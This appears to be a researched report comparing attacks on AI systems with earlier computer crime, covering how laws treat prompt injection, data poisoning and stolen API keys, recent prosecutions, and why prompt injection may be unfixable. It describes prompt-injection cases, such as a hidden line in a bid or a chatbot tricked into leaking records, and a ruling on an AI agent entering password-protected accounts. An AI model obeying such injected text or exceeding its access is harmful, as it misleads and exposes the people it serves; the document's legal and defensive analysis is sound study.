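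Lawful opposition works only if people know what a system does. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Santa Cruz was one of several California cities whose data had gone into Flock's national network without city officials' knowledge. Residents could not have complained to the council about data sharing that the council did not know about. Once the facts came out, Santa Cruz voted to end its contract, without opponents needing to damage any cameras.

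A protester under an authoritarian government may have no council to persuade, so the case for fooling face recognition systems is much stronger. Artists are somewhere in between, because they can sue AI companies or campaign for new laws, but both take years. Meanwhile, they cannot tell whether a developer has respected their request not to use their pictures.

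## When is an attack on an AI system a crime, and are attackers caught?

An attack on an AI system is almost always a crime if the attacker uses someone else's password or key, damages the system, or uses threats or lies to get money. The law is much less clear when someone only feeds the system misleading text or pictures through a route open to them. Police have caught some attackers, but most computer crime never leads to an arrest.

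### The offences

The main computer crime laws are older than LLMs. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986, the UK Computer Misuse Act from 1990, and the EU directive on attacks against information systems from 2013. The directive sets minimum rules that member states must put into their criminal law, but they can adopt stricter ones.

| Offence | United States | United Kingdom | EU directive |
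|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Entering a computer, or a closed part of it, and obtaining information | Trying to reach a program or data while knowing one has no permission | Entering a system without permission by getting past a security measure |
| Damage | Sending code, commands or information to impair a system or its data on purpose | An unauthorised act that someone knows is unauthorised, meant to impair a computer, program or data, or reckless about doing so | Seriously disrupting a system, or deleting or altering data |
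| Fraud | Unauthorised access as part of a fraud, or ordinary fraud | Ordinary fraud, which includes lying to a machine | Left to other laws |
| Extortion | Demanding money with a threat to damage a computer or release its data | Blackmail | Left to other laws |

The leading American case on unauthorised access began when Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a number-plate database at the request of a man who had offered him about $5,000 and was working with the FBI. Van Buren was allowed to use the database only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with him in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The majority compared access to a gate that is either open or closed to a particular person. Taking information breaks this part of the Act only if the gate is closed to that person, so an officer who is allowed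 to use a database does not break the Act by searching it for a forbidden reason.

By this test, a police officer whose job gives them access to plate-camera records does not break the CFAA by using them to stalk a former partner, though the stalking is still a crime.

A year earlier, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, had found that four regional appeals courts treated a breach of a workplace policy or a website's terms as a possible crime, while three read the law more narrowly. Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the narrower reading would win, and they welcomed it because honest researchers worry about breaking terms of service and criminals don't.

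The Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a contract rule. The digital rights group EFF finds this odd, since most of the opinion favors technical limits. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a ruling that an AI agent may have broken the Act by entering password-protected Amazon accounts. Cooley thinks the ruling could make breaches of a website's terms relevant again.

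### Four acts under these laws

Courts have plenty of experience with cases like the first row of this table. The other rows are predictions.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen API key | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Sending a prompt injection to a public chatbot | Disputed, unless it damages the system | Probably a crime if the sender means to impair the chatbot or its data | Probably a crime only if it gets past a security measure, alters data or seriously disrupts the service |
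| Publishing poisoned images on one's own site | Doubtful | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Wearing clothing that defeats face recognition | Not a computer crime | Not a computer crime | Not a computer crime |

A stolen API key lets an attacker into an account that only the customer is allowed to use. Microsoft relies on this in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against Storm-2139, the network that resold stolen AI access. Microsoft says three of the users it is suing do not appear to have made any forbidden images, but it still accuses them of unlawful access. All three laws also cover selling keys or passwords for such use, so a reseller can be guilty without using the model.

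An AI server with no password, like those that scanners looked for in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, is a harder case. An American prosecutor would have to show that access to the server was restricted at all, and the EU directive covers only intruders who get past a security measure. British law doesn't require a security measure, only that the intruder knew they had no permission.

Lawyers disagree most about prompt injection. Anyone may use a public chatbot, so they dispute whether a cleverly worded message takes the sender into a closed part of the system. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, find support for both answers in *Van Buren*. Some passages describe access as entering a place, which the sender does not do. The sender is more like a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining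 information that is off limits, which would cover secrets the sender tricks the chatbot into revealing.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection is unauthorised access, because the sender deliberately gets past code that limits what the model may produce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues instead that getting past a filter is only misuse of a system the person is allowed to use. The second view seems stronger when someone gets a chatbot to write forbidden text, because the text did not exist until the model wrote it, but Kilovaty's seems stronger when a hospital's AI assistant gives a patient someone else's test results, which the patient could never have opened directly.

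Prosecutors have an easier case if the injection disrupts the system for other people. American judges have found damage even when a flood of emails slowed a company's communications, but they have generally not counted a leak of secret information as damage. Albert and colleagues therefore think someone is more likely to be liable for crashing a chatbot, or for making it give other users false answers, than for extracting its hidden instructions.

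In Britain, a prosecutor could charge someone who sends a chatbot malicious instructions with impairing a program or the reliability of its data, which would avoid the argument about whether the sender got past an access barrier. English judges held in 2006 that a company that accepts emails does not thereby consent to receiving millions sent to disrupt its system. A hospital could similarly argue that it invites questions to its chatbot, but not instructions to ignore the chatbot's rules.

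Indirect injection, such as a line hidden in a referral letter, is harder to prosecute under the American Act. Khanna points out in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the attacker never crosses an access barrier, while the AI agent that reads the text has permission to access everything it opens. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the agent as a tool, but judges have not settled who is responsible for an agent's access. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes a panel that left open whether an agent's provider could be considered the party accessing a website's servers.

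This uncertainty does little to help fraudsters. If a sentence hidden in a bid helps the bidder win a city contract, prosecutors can charge the bidder with fraud without proving unauthorised access. Britain's Fraud Act explicitly covers false representations made to a machine, with no human involved.

Researchers who test AI systems also face legal risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its lawyers to decline cases against good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023). But the department can change that policy, and companies can still sue. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question".

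Siva Kumar and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably count as damage, but their example was a model that learns from what its users send it, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. An artist who posts Nightshade pictures on her own site sends nothing to the developer, whose crawler collects them. Albert and colleagues consider it arguable that someone who knows a model will train on poisoned data is deliberately using the developer to deliver it, but they call this a novel theory. An American prosecutor would also have to prove that the artist intended damage. The artist could reply that she wanted developers to leave her pictures alone, and that only those who ignored her notice were affected.

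British law requires only recklessness about the damage, but a prosecutor would still have to show that publishing her own picture was an unauthorised act against someone else's computer. Breaking into a hospital's server to poison its dosing policy is such an act.

Clothing that defeats face recognition is the easiest of the four acts to defend. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that evasion was unlikely to break the CFAA even under the broader reading, because it leaves the system intact and only causes a wrong answer. They were considering altered queries to an online service, and someone who walks past a camera does not even send a query. Other laws may still apply. British police can, in some circumstances, order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity, and refusing is an offence. The rule was clearly written for masks, so a court might have to decide whether it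 covers a patterned scarf that leaves the face visible. A disguise can also be part of a fraud, as Eric Jaklitsch's wigs were in California.

### What happened to three sets of attackers

Matthew Lane, who extorted the school software company PowerSchool, was 20 when a judge sentenced him in October 2025. He had pleaded guilty to extortion, conspiracy, unauthorised access and aggravated identity theft. The judge gave him four years in prison and three years of supervised release, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to repay $14,075,540.58, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025).

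Prosecutors told the judge that Lane had acted out of greed and had a long history of hacking, according to The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*. The alleged attacks went back to 2021, when he was 15 or 16. The Record reports that prosecutors sought a seven-year sentence, while CyberScoop reports eight.

The repayment order is about 87 times the roughly $161,000 he forfeited. At $1,000 a month, he would need more than 1,100 years to pay it. A $2 million order would probably have frightened a would-be extortionist just as much, since few 20-year-olds could pay that either.

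In August 2026, Australian police charged two Perth men, aged 21 and 23, over TeamPCP's supply-chain attacks, which had reached AI tools such as LiteLLM. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports 14 charges in total. The younger man's charges include unauthorised modification of data, handling at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime, and refusing to hand over device passwords. Police allege that both men were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their work, but a court has yet to decide whether any of this is true.

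TeamPCP may not have been motivated only by money. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) cites researchers who found that the group also used a program that wiped machines in Iran. Destroying data without demanding a ransom earns nothing, so someone in the group may have had a political motive or enjoyed causing damage.

The TeamPCP attacks hit more than 1,000 organisations, but finding a suspect did not take very sophisticated methods. Private researchers traced one man through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, says he learned the identity of the younger of the two suspects in June and was in contact with him for about two months before the arrest.

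Storm-2139 has faced a lawsuit instead. Microsoft sued under the CFAA and copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, and asked for damages and court orders. A civil case cannot send anyone to prison, but it requires less proof than a prosecution, and this one let Microsoft seize a website within weeks. Microsoft dropped its claims against one defendant, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case.

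Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists seizures but no arrests for Storm-2139. It also mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after other lawsuits, so a civil case can lead to a criminal one. In the Egyptian case, this took more than a year.

Prosecutors and Microsoft could base these cases on stolen logins, altered software and threats, which computer crime laws already covered. The cases therefore don't test the disputed law on prompt injection or poisoned images.

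### How often attackers are caught

Police statistics do not usually separate attacks on AI from other computer crime. The best-known estimate of the arrest rate for computer crime in general dates from 2018. In *To Catch a Hacker*, the American think tank Third Way estimated that about 3 in 1,000 reported incidents led to an arrest, or closer to 1 in 2,000 when unreported incidents are included.

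Each criminal's risk of arrest is higher than this, because one person can commit many attacks. If ten people committed 1,000 attacks between them and police arrested three of the ten, the arrest rate would be 0.3% per attack but 30% per attacker. A prolific group such as TeamPCP also leaves more evidence and gives police more reason to investigate.

Even so, the arrest rate is too low to deter many thieves. In the earlier invented example, someone who looked for exposed API keys at 1,000 hospitals could expect to find 20 and make $35,000. Suppose each theft carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, and the thief counts punishment as a $50,000 loss. The expected cost of punishment is 20 × 0.003 × $50,000 = $3,000, which leaves an expected profit of $32,000. To wipe out that profit, police would have to catch thieves about 12 times as often, or thieves would have to count punishment as a loss of more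 than $580,000.

Becker gives evidence that the chance of conviction usually deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that more arrests would help more than longer sentences. That may be especially true of young offenders, who might not think much about the difference between a four-year sentence and an eight-year one. The Australian police commander Graeme Marshall says his force sees many young people in cybercrime. But the people arrested are a biased sample, since beginners are more likely to reuse an old nickname or password, and older criminals may be better at hiding.

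More arrests are unlikely where local police refuse to cooperate, as with the Storm-2139 defendant in Iran. Spending limits and quick cancellation of stolen keys can still reduce what attackers there earn.

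## How do these attacks compare with attacks on earlier digital technologies?

People attack AI for much the same reasons as they attacked earlier computers, and usually with equally simple methods. There are two main differences. First, a criminal trade in stolen LLM access developed within about two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas ransomware took decades to become a business. Second, some flaws in AI models may never be fully fixed, while engineers eventually found good fixes for comparable flaws in telephones and websites.

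### Opponents of computers and their owners

Protesters attacked or occupied computer centres at North American universities at least 27 times between 1968 and 1971 (Larson, 2023, *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968–1971*). They tried to destroy the equipment in ten cases and occupied or shut down the centre in the other 17.

The first computer centre that protesters destroyed was at Sir George Williams University in Montreal. In spring 1968, six West Indian students accused a biology professor of giving Black students lower marks than white ones. Over the following months, they lost faith in the university's handling of the complaint. In January 1969, a student newspaper printed the minutes of a private meeting at which administrators had worried about protecting the computer centre. The protesters had planned to occupy the administrative offices but chose the computer centre instead.

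For two weeks the occupiers looked after the computer, even checking the room's temperature and humidity, because it gave them leverage. Then riot police raided the building, students smashed the machines with an axe, and a fire broke out. The police and the occupiers blamed each other for the fire. The damage came to about $2 million.

Larson thinks the occupiers and most of the other campus attackers cared about racism or the Vietnam War, and picked the computer because the university could not easily do without it. The reporter who called the occupiers "the first Luddites of the electronic age" therefore misread them, in Larson's view. In May 1970, about 150 protesters seized a New York University computer worth at least $2 million and demanded $100,000 to bail out jailed members of the Black Panther Party. They left two days later without the money. Two mathematicians then found a fuse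 burning towards jugs of homemade napalm on top of the machine, and put it out. An investigator who saw only the ransom demand might have mistaken this for a crime for profit.

Other protesters did object to what a computer was used for. Students at the University of Maryland tried to get into the computer centre after learning that the CIA was funding research there into computer vision, which might have helped with surveillance in the jungle. Protesters targeted Dow Chemical because it made nearly all the napalm that American forces used in Vietnam, according to Time's *Students Ire Against Fire*. In November 1969, a group called the Beaver 55 entered Dow's data centre in Michigan and erased tapes of chemical and biological research. That account comes from HipPlanet, a website about hippies, so it needs support from another source. A library index entry, University of Northern Iowa's *8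 tell of destroying draft records, and computer equipment at Dow Chemical* (1969), confirms that people publicly claimed such an attack ten days later, though it mentions equipment rather than tapes.

Erasing tapes could do more harm than smashing machines. Larson cites a university computing official who thought the burnt hardware in Montreal was easy to replace, unlike the thousands of hours of programming on the punch cards that the occupiers threw out of the windows. Extortionists who steal or lock a hospital's records also rely on the data being worth more than the machines that hold it.

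The deadliest campus attack came on 24 August 1970, when four men blew up a van full of explosives outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their target was the Army Mathematics Research Center on the upper floors. The explosion destroyed four computers and killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physics researcher in the basement whose work was unrelated to the centre, according to UW–Madison Physics' *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*. It also broke windows in the intensive care unit of the hospital across the street, and a nursing student told UW–Madison News that her job that night was to pick glass off the patients.

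The French group CLODO came closer to opposing computers themselves. Between 1980 and 1983 it burned or bombed offices of computer companies, mostly around Toulouse, and a local government computer centre, where the damage reached 30 million francs. Its members said they worked in data processing themselves, and called the computer "the favorite tool of the dominant". They objected to files on citizens and to surveillance, much as people who cut down number-plate cameras do now. Nobody was seriously hurt, and police never identified any members.

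Some attackers had no group behind them. *Computer Abuse Perpetrators and Vulnerabilities of Computer Systems* (Parker, 1975) describes four firearm attacks on computers. One concerned national politics, and a computer operator frustrated with his job carried out another. Parker presumed that citizens fed up with government bureaucracy carried out the other two.

### Curious outsiders

From the 1950s, the American long-distance telephone network controlled its equipment with audible tones sent over the same lines as callers' voices. A 2,600-hertz tone indicated that a line was free. Anyone who could imitate the tones could take control of a line and make free calls. Some people whistled the 2,600-hertz tone, some used a toy whistle from a cereal box, and others built electronic "blue boxes" that played all the control tones.

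Many of these *phone phreaks* mainly wanted to explore the network, but people could also use the same trick to make money. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak sold blue boxes to other students before they founded Apple. The telephone company eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach, and the boxes stopped working.

In 1983, a group of young men and teenagers in Milwaukee used home computers and telephone lines to get into dozens of large computers, including ones at a bank, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. They called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. They often needed only a default password that nobody had changed. At the hospital they deleted some billing files to hide their traces, which caused about $1,500 of damage.

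One member, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, told Congress that he first thought about the ethics of the intrusions when the FBI knocked on his door. He was probably honest about his motive, since the group made no money. But the hospital still had to find out what the intruders had changed, and could not have known at first that they were only curious. American federal law had no specific offence for what they did, so two of them pleaded guilty to making harassing phone calls.

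### Insiders, spammers and extortionists

Computer crime for profit predates both the campus occupations and the 414s. Parker's file held 375 reported cases of computer abuse going back 17 years, to about 1958. Parker and his colleagues interviewed 17 culprits, most of whom had committed the offence through their own jobs. Ten of their 15 cases involved financial fraud or theft. Gains averaged $500,000 in the eight cases where the researchers could total them.

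Money was seldom their only motive. Fifteen of the 17 interviewees said they had seen the crime as a game against the computer and the organisation that owned it. Twelve saw a great moral difference between harming people and harming organisations. Either attitude would be unsurprising among today's extortionists, though people who agree to long interviews with researchers may not be typical criminals.

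Stealing computing power is just as old. Staff in computer rooms used or sold computer time without permission, and students looked for flaws in shared university machines to use them for free. *Criminals con the computer*, a 1974 newspaper article, lists the theft of computer time as a separate type of crime. Resellers of stolen LLM access also sell computing power that isn't theirs, but they can reach customers all over the world.

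In December 1989, someone mailed the first well-known ransomware on about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. The recipients included delegates to an AIDS conference. After the computer had started about 90 times, the program hid folders, scrambled file names and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama.

The scheme had little chance of making money. If each disk cost $2 to copy and post, an invented figure for illustration, the sender would have spent $40,000 and needed 212 victims, or about 1% of recipients, to pay just to break even. Those victims would have had to send a money order to Panama and trust a stranger to reply. The program scrambled only the names of files, not their contents, and experts soon released a free tool that undid the damage. Police arrested Joseph Popp, an American biologist, who said in his defence that he had meant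 to give the money to AIDS research. A British judge found him unfit to stand trial.

Spammers found a workable business much sooner, because they could sell goods and take ordinary card payments. They can make money even if very few people buy. In 2008, researchers who had taken control of part of a spam network counted 28 sales from almost 350 million emails, or one for every 12.5 million. Such a low sales rate can be profitable only if a message costs almost nothing to send.

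Criminals using ransomware lacked a good way to collect ransoms until Bitcoin appeared in 2009. In 2013, a program called CryptoLocker showed how well Bitcoin worked for extortion, because victims could pay from anywhere within hours and no bank could reverse the payment. By then criminals also used stronger encryption, so victims without a backup had little choice but to pay.

In February 2016, ransomware cut off Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles from its records for more than a week, and staff went back to paper and fax machines. Early news reports put the demand at more than $3 million, but the hospital said it had paid 40 bitcoin, then worth about $17,000. That was 90 times the ransom demanded from each victim of the AIDS disk, but it was small compared with what staying offline would have cost the hospital.

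The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 did far more damage but brought in much less money per victim. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attackers demanded $300 or more from each victim but collected about $140,000 in total, less than a dollar per computer.

The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but the motive is still disputed. Victims paid into only three bitcoin accounts, so the attackers had no easy way to tell who had paid and whose files to restore. That suggests careless criminals, a program released by accident before it was finished, or sabotage disguised as extortion. Since North Korea does steal money, a bungled attempt to make money seems at least as likely as sabotage.

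### Spammers against filters that learn

Spammers were also among the first people to attack machine learning for profit. In the early 2000s, many email programs adopted *Bayesian filters*, which learn from messages that the user has marked as spam or as real mail. For each word, the filter calculates how much more common the word is in spam than in real mail. It then multiplies these ratios:

odds of spam = *s* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

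- *s* is the odds before the filter looks at the words, for example 1 if half of all mail is spam.
- Each *r* is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the share of real mail that contains it.

Suppose "refinance" is 20 times as common in spam as in real mail, and "cheap" is 5 times as common. The odds that a message with both words is spam are 100 to 1. The spammer then adds "meeting", which is 10 times as common in real mail, and "thesis", which is 20 times as common. The odds fall to 100 ÷ 200, or 1 to 2, and the filter lets the message through.

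This is evasion, because the filter has not changed. The attack becomes data poisoning if the user marks many such messages as spam and the filter learns from them. If "meeting" becomes as common in spam as in real mail, its ratio rises to 1 and the word no longer helps real messages get through. If it becomes more common in spam than in real mail, a colleague's meeting invitation may end up in the spam folder.

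John Graham-Cumming demonstrated two versions of the evasion attack at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to spam, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the messages. In the second, he put a hidden image in each email so that a request for the image would show that the message had reached its reader. He sent 10,000 messages to one user and used the results to train a second filter, which could find a small set of words that got spam past the first. This worked, but sending 10,000 messages to study one inbox is impractical for a spammer who makes one sale from millions of emails. The user could also stop the attack by turning off automatic image loading.

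Later experiments gave mixed results. Researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the filter was blocking more real mail. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that well-chosen words got spam past a filter. Retraining the filter stopped the attack, even when some of the new training messages were part of the attack.

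Nobody has ever built a spam filter that can't be fooled. Email remained usable because developers kept retraining the filters and stopped spammers from finding out which messages were blocked, and because a spam message that gets through usually wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time.

### Four points of comparison

The dates in the next table are rough, since they depend on what counts as adoption and what counts as a business.

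| Technology | Time until crime became a business | Order of motives | Usual weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early computers | Recorded abuse within about 7 years of the first commercial sales in the US | Profit, then opposition | Careless handling of data | Better procedures and locks |
| Long-distance telephone network | Ten years or more | Mostly curiosity, then profit | Control tones that callers could imitate | A separate control channel |
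| Email | A few years after the public began using it in the 1990s | Profit almost from the start | Anyone can send a message | None, but filters contain the problem |
| Personal computers (ransomware) | 24 years from the AIDS disk to CryptoLocker | Pranks and curiosity, then profit | Tricked users and out-of-date software | Updates and backups |
| LLMs | About 18 months from ChatGPT's release to Sysdig's first report of LLMjacking | Curiosity, profit and opposition within about two years | Stolen keys and tampered software | Possible for keys and software, perhaps not for prompt injection |

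Crime that needs buyers started faster with LLMs than with earlier digital technologies, but this was due more to how well equipped criminals were than to AI itself. By 2024 they had cryptocurrency, forums for selling stolen logins, and experience of running up bills on other people's cloud accounts. The makers of the AIDS disk and the first blue boxes had none of these. The comparison also depends on where one starts AI's history. If it starts with Bayesian spam filters, attackers seeking money appeared almost immediately.

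Motives do not appear in a fixed order, which seems to depend on who can reach the technology. When a computer filled a locked room, employees were best placed to abuse it, and many of them wanted money. Protesters could reach it only by entering the building. Curious teenagers became a problem once people could connect to computers by telephone. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT from its first day, so hobbyists, thieves and opponents could all start attacking it at about the same time.

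The best old figures on ordinary weaknesses are Parker's. He could identify the main weakness in 362 of his cases:

| Main weakness | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor control of data that people handled by hand | 147 | 41% |
| Weak control of who could enter the room | 46 | 13% |
| Poor operating procedures | 43 | 12% |
| Dishonest business practices | 41 | 11% |
| Poor control of programs | 33 | 9% |
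| Flaws in the operating system (the software that runs the computer) | 24 | 7% |
| Someone using another person's password | 19 | 5% |
| Poor control of magnetic tapes | 9 | 2% |

Only 7% of these cases depended on the kind of technical flaw that people now associate with hacking. A clerk who could change a payment form before anyone typed it in did not need to break the computer's security. No equivalent table exists for AI. The study of 133 AI incidents reports a similar figure, but it also counted accidents, so the similarity is a coincidence. Google's findings support the same conclusion as Parker's, but they don't include a total.

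Parker's figures probably understate the use of stolen passwords. He suspected it was so common that few victims bothered to report it. Records of attacks on AI are more likely to omit subtle manipulation than stolen logins.

### Is the flaw in AI new?

Comiter argued in 2019 that attacks on AI are a fundamentally new kind of attack. An ordinary security flaw is usually a programmer's or user's mistake, which someone can correct. A model can fail even if its builders did their jobs well, because it learns patterns from a limited set of examples and an attacker can make any number of variations that were not among them, such as a stop sign with tape in an unusual place. Comiter concluded that no state-of-the-art model was safe from attack.

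Security researchers have long debated whether to announce flaws in ordinary software or keep quiet about them. Few people know about such a flaw at first, but it is usually easy to repair once they do. Comiter pointed out that the situation is reversed with AI, where the flaw is widely known but nobody has a repair for it.

Parts of the claim go too far. Comiter wrote that physical objects could now be used in cyberattacks "for the first time", but a toy whistle could control a telephone network half a century earlier. The telephone flaw also came from the system's design rather than a programming mistake, because engineers had chosen to send voices and control signals along the same line. The new problem may be that nobody knows how to redesign an AI model, as engineers redesigned the telephone network, without losing what makes it useful.

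Prompt injection offers the clearest case against an easy fix. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, the database flaw that the NIST taxonomy also mentions. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may get the database to run it. A *parameterised query* prevents this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

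An LLM has no such blank, because it receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's message as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the patient's message, or train the model to prioritize the hospital's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still treat any part of the sequence as an instruction.

The NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to expect the same fix to work. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them.

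The practical advice is therefore to limit an LLM's authority so that, while it is reading text from someone, it can do only what that person could do. Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, already has a limit like this on what it can read. Even with that limit, a patient might still get a bad answer about their own medicine. If a hospital cannot accept the remaining risk, David C thinks an LLM may be the wrong tool.

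"May never" is a judgement about LLMs as they work now. The telephone company solved its problem by sending control signals over a separate channel, and somebody may design a language model that makes a similar separation. But this is much harder for an AI assistant, which has to interpret a patient's message to act on it, than it was for telephone equipment, which could carry a conversation without interpreting it.

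SQL injection also suggests how long attacks can continue after a fix exists. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Another decade of break-ins led to safer tools, and the flaw is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build LLMs into most of their software. LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

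### Why criminals still use stolen passwords

The claim that AI has a new and perhaps permanent flaw can be true even though criminals in recorded cases mostly use stolen credentials and poisoned software, because a weakness can exist without attackers choosing to exploit it. Comiter also defines an AI attack as manipulation that makes the system malfunction, which excludes someone who uses a stolen key exactly as its owner would.

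The payoff formula explains why a thief would choose stolen passwords over prompt injection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief who wants a hospital's patient records spends an average of $200 for each successful entry with a stolen password, and would spend $2,000 for each successful prompt injection, because most attempts fail or reach an assistant with access to little data. The thief uses passwords every time, so the hospital's log of past attacks contains no prompt injections, even though the hospital cannot fix the flaw that allows them.

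Now suppose the hospital requires a second login check, which raises the cost of using a stolen password to $3,000. Prompt injection is now cheaper, so the thief switches to it without any new discovery about AI. The thief would also switch if the hospital gave its assistant access to every record and the cost of a successful injection fell to $100. Past crimes therefore don't reliably predict what criminals will do after defences or permissions change.

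Telephone phreaking shows that a design flaw can become the usual method of attack. Phreaks did not steal passwords, because playing a tone into the phone was easier. Prompt injection is also easy to attempt, and the main limit on its criminal use may be that most assistants can do little for a thief.

Each kind of attack can also make the other easier. Comiter accepts that many attacks on models begin with an ordinary break-in, since a stolen copy of the model or its data makes it easier to design an input that fools the model. Better passwords would stop some of these attacks, but not one in which a patient writes a misleading message from their own account.

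### Where the comparison with ransomware may fail

Early ransomware such as the AIDS disks was not a big business, partly because criminals had no fast way to take payments that banks could not reverse. Today's attackers already have cryptocurrency, so something else must be keeping prompt injection and data poisoning from becoming big business.

Attacking an AI system doesn't give an extortionist a strong threat, because most hospitals can still do without an AI assistant and someone who has poisoned a model has no decryption key to sell. Stolen records still give an extortionist more to bargain with.

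The comparison with earlier technologies may also understate how quickly attacks on AI will develop. Ransomware attackers needed a way to collect payment because each victim had to decide to pay. Resellers of stolen LLM access collect from willing customers, which is partly why that trade grew so quickly. If an AI agent can pay invoices, an attacker could trick it into sending them money directly, without a ransom note or a negotiation.

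In that case, attackers would still need the agent to have permission to spend money. Hospitals can decide whether their assistant may approve a payment without a person checking it, whereas they had no control over the invention of bitcoin.
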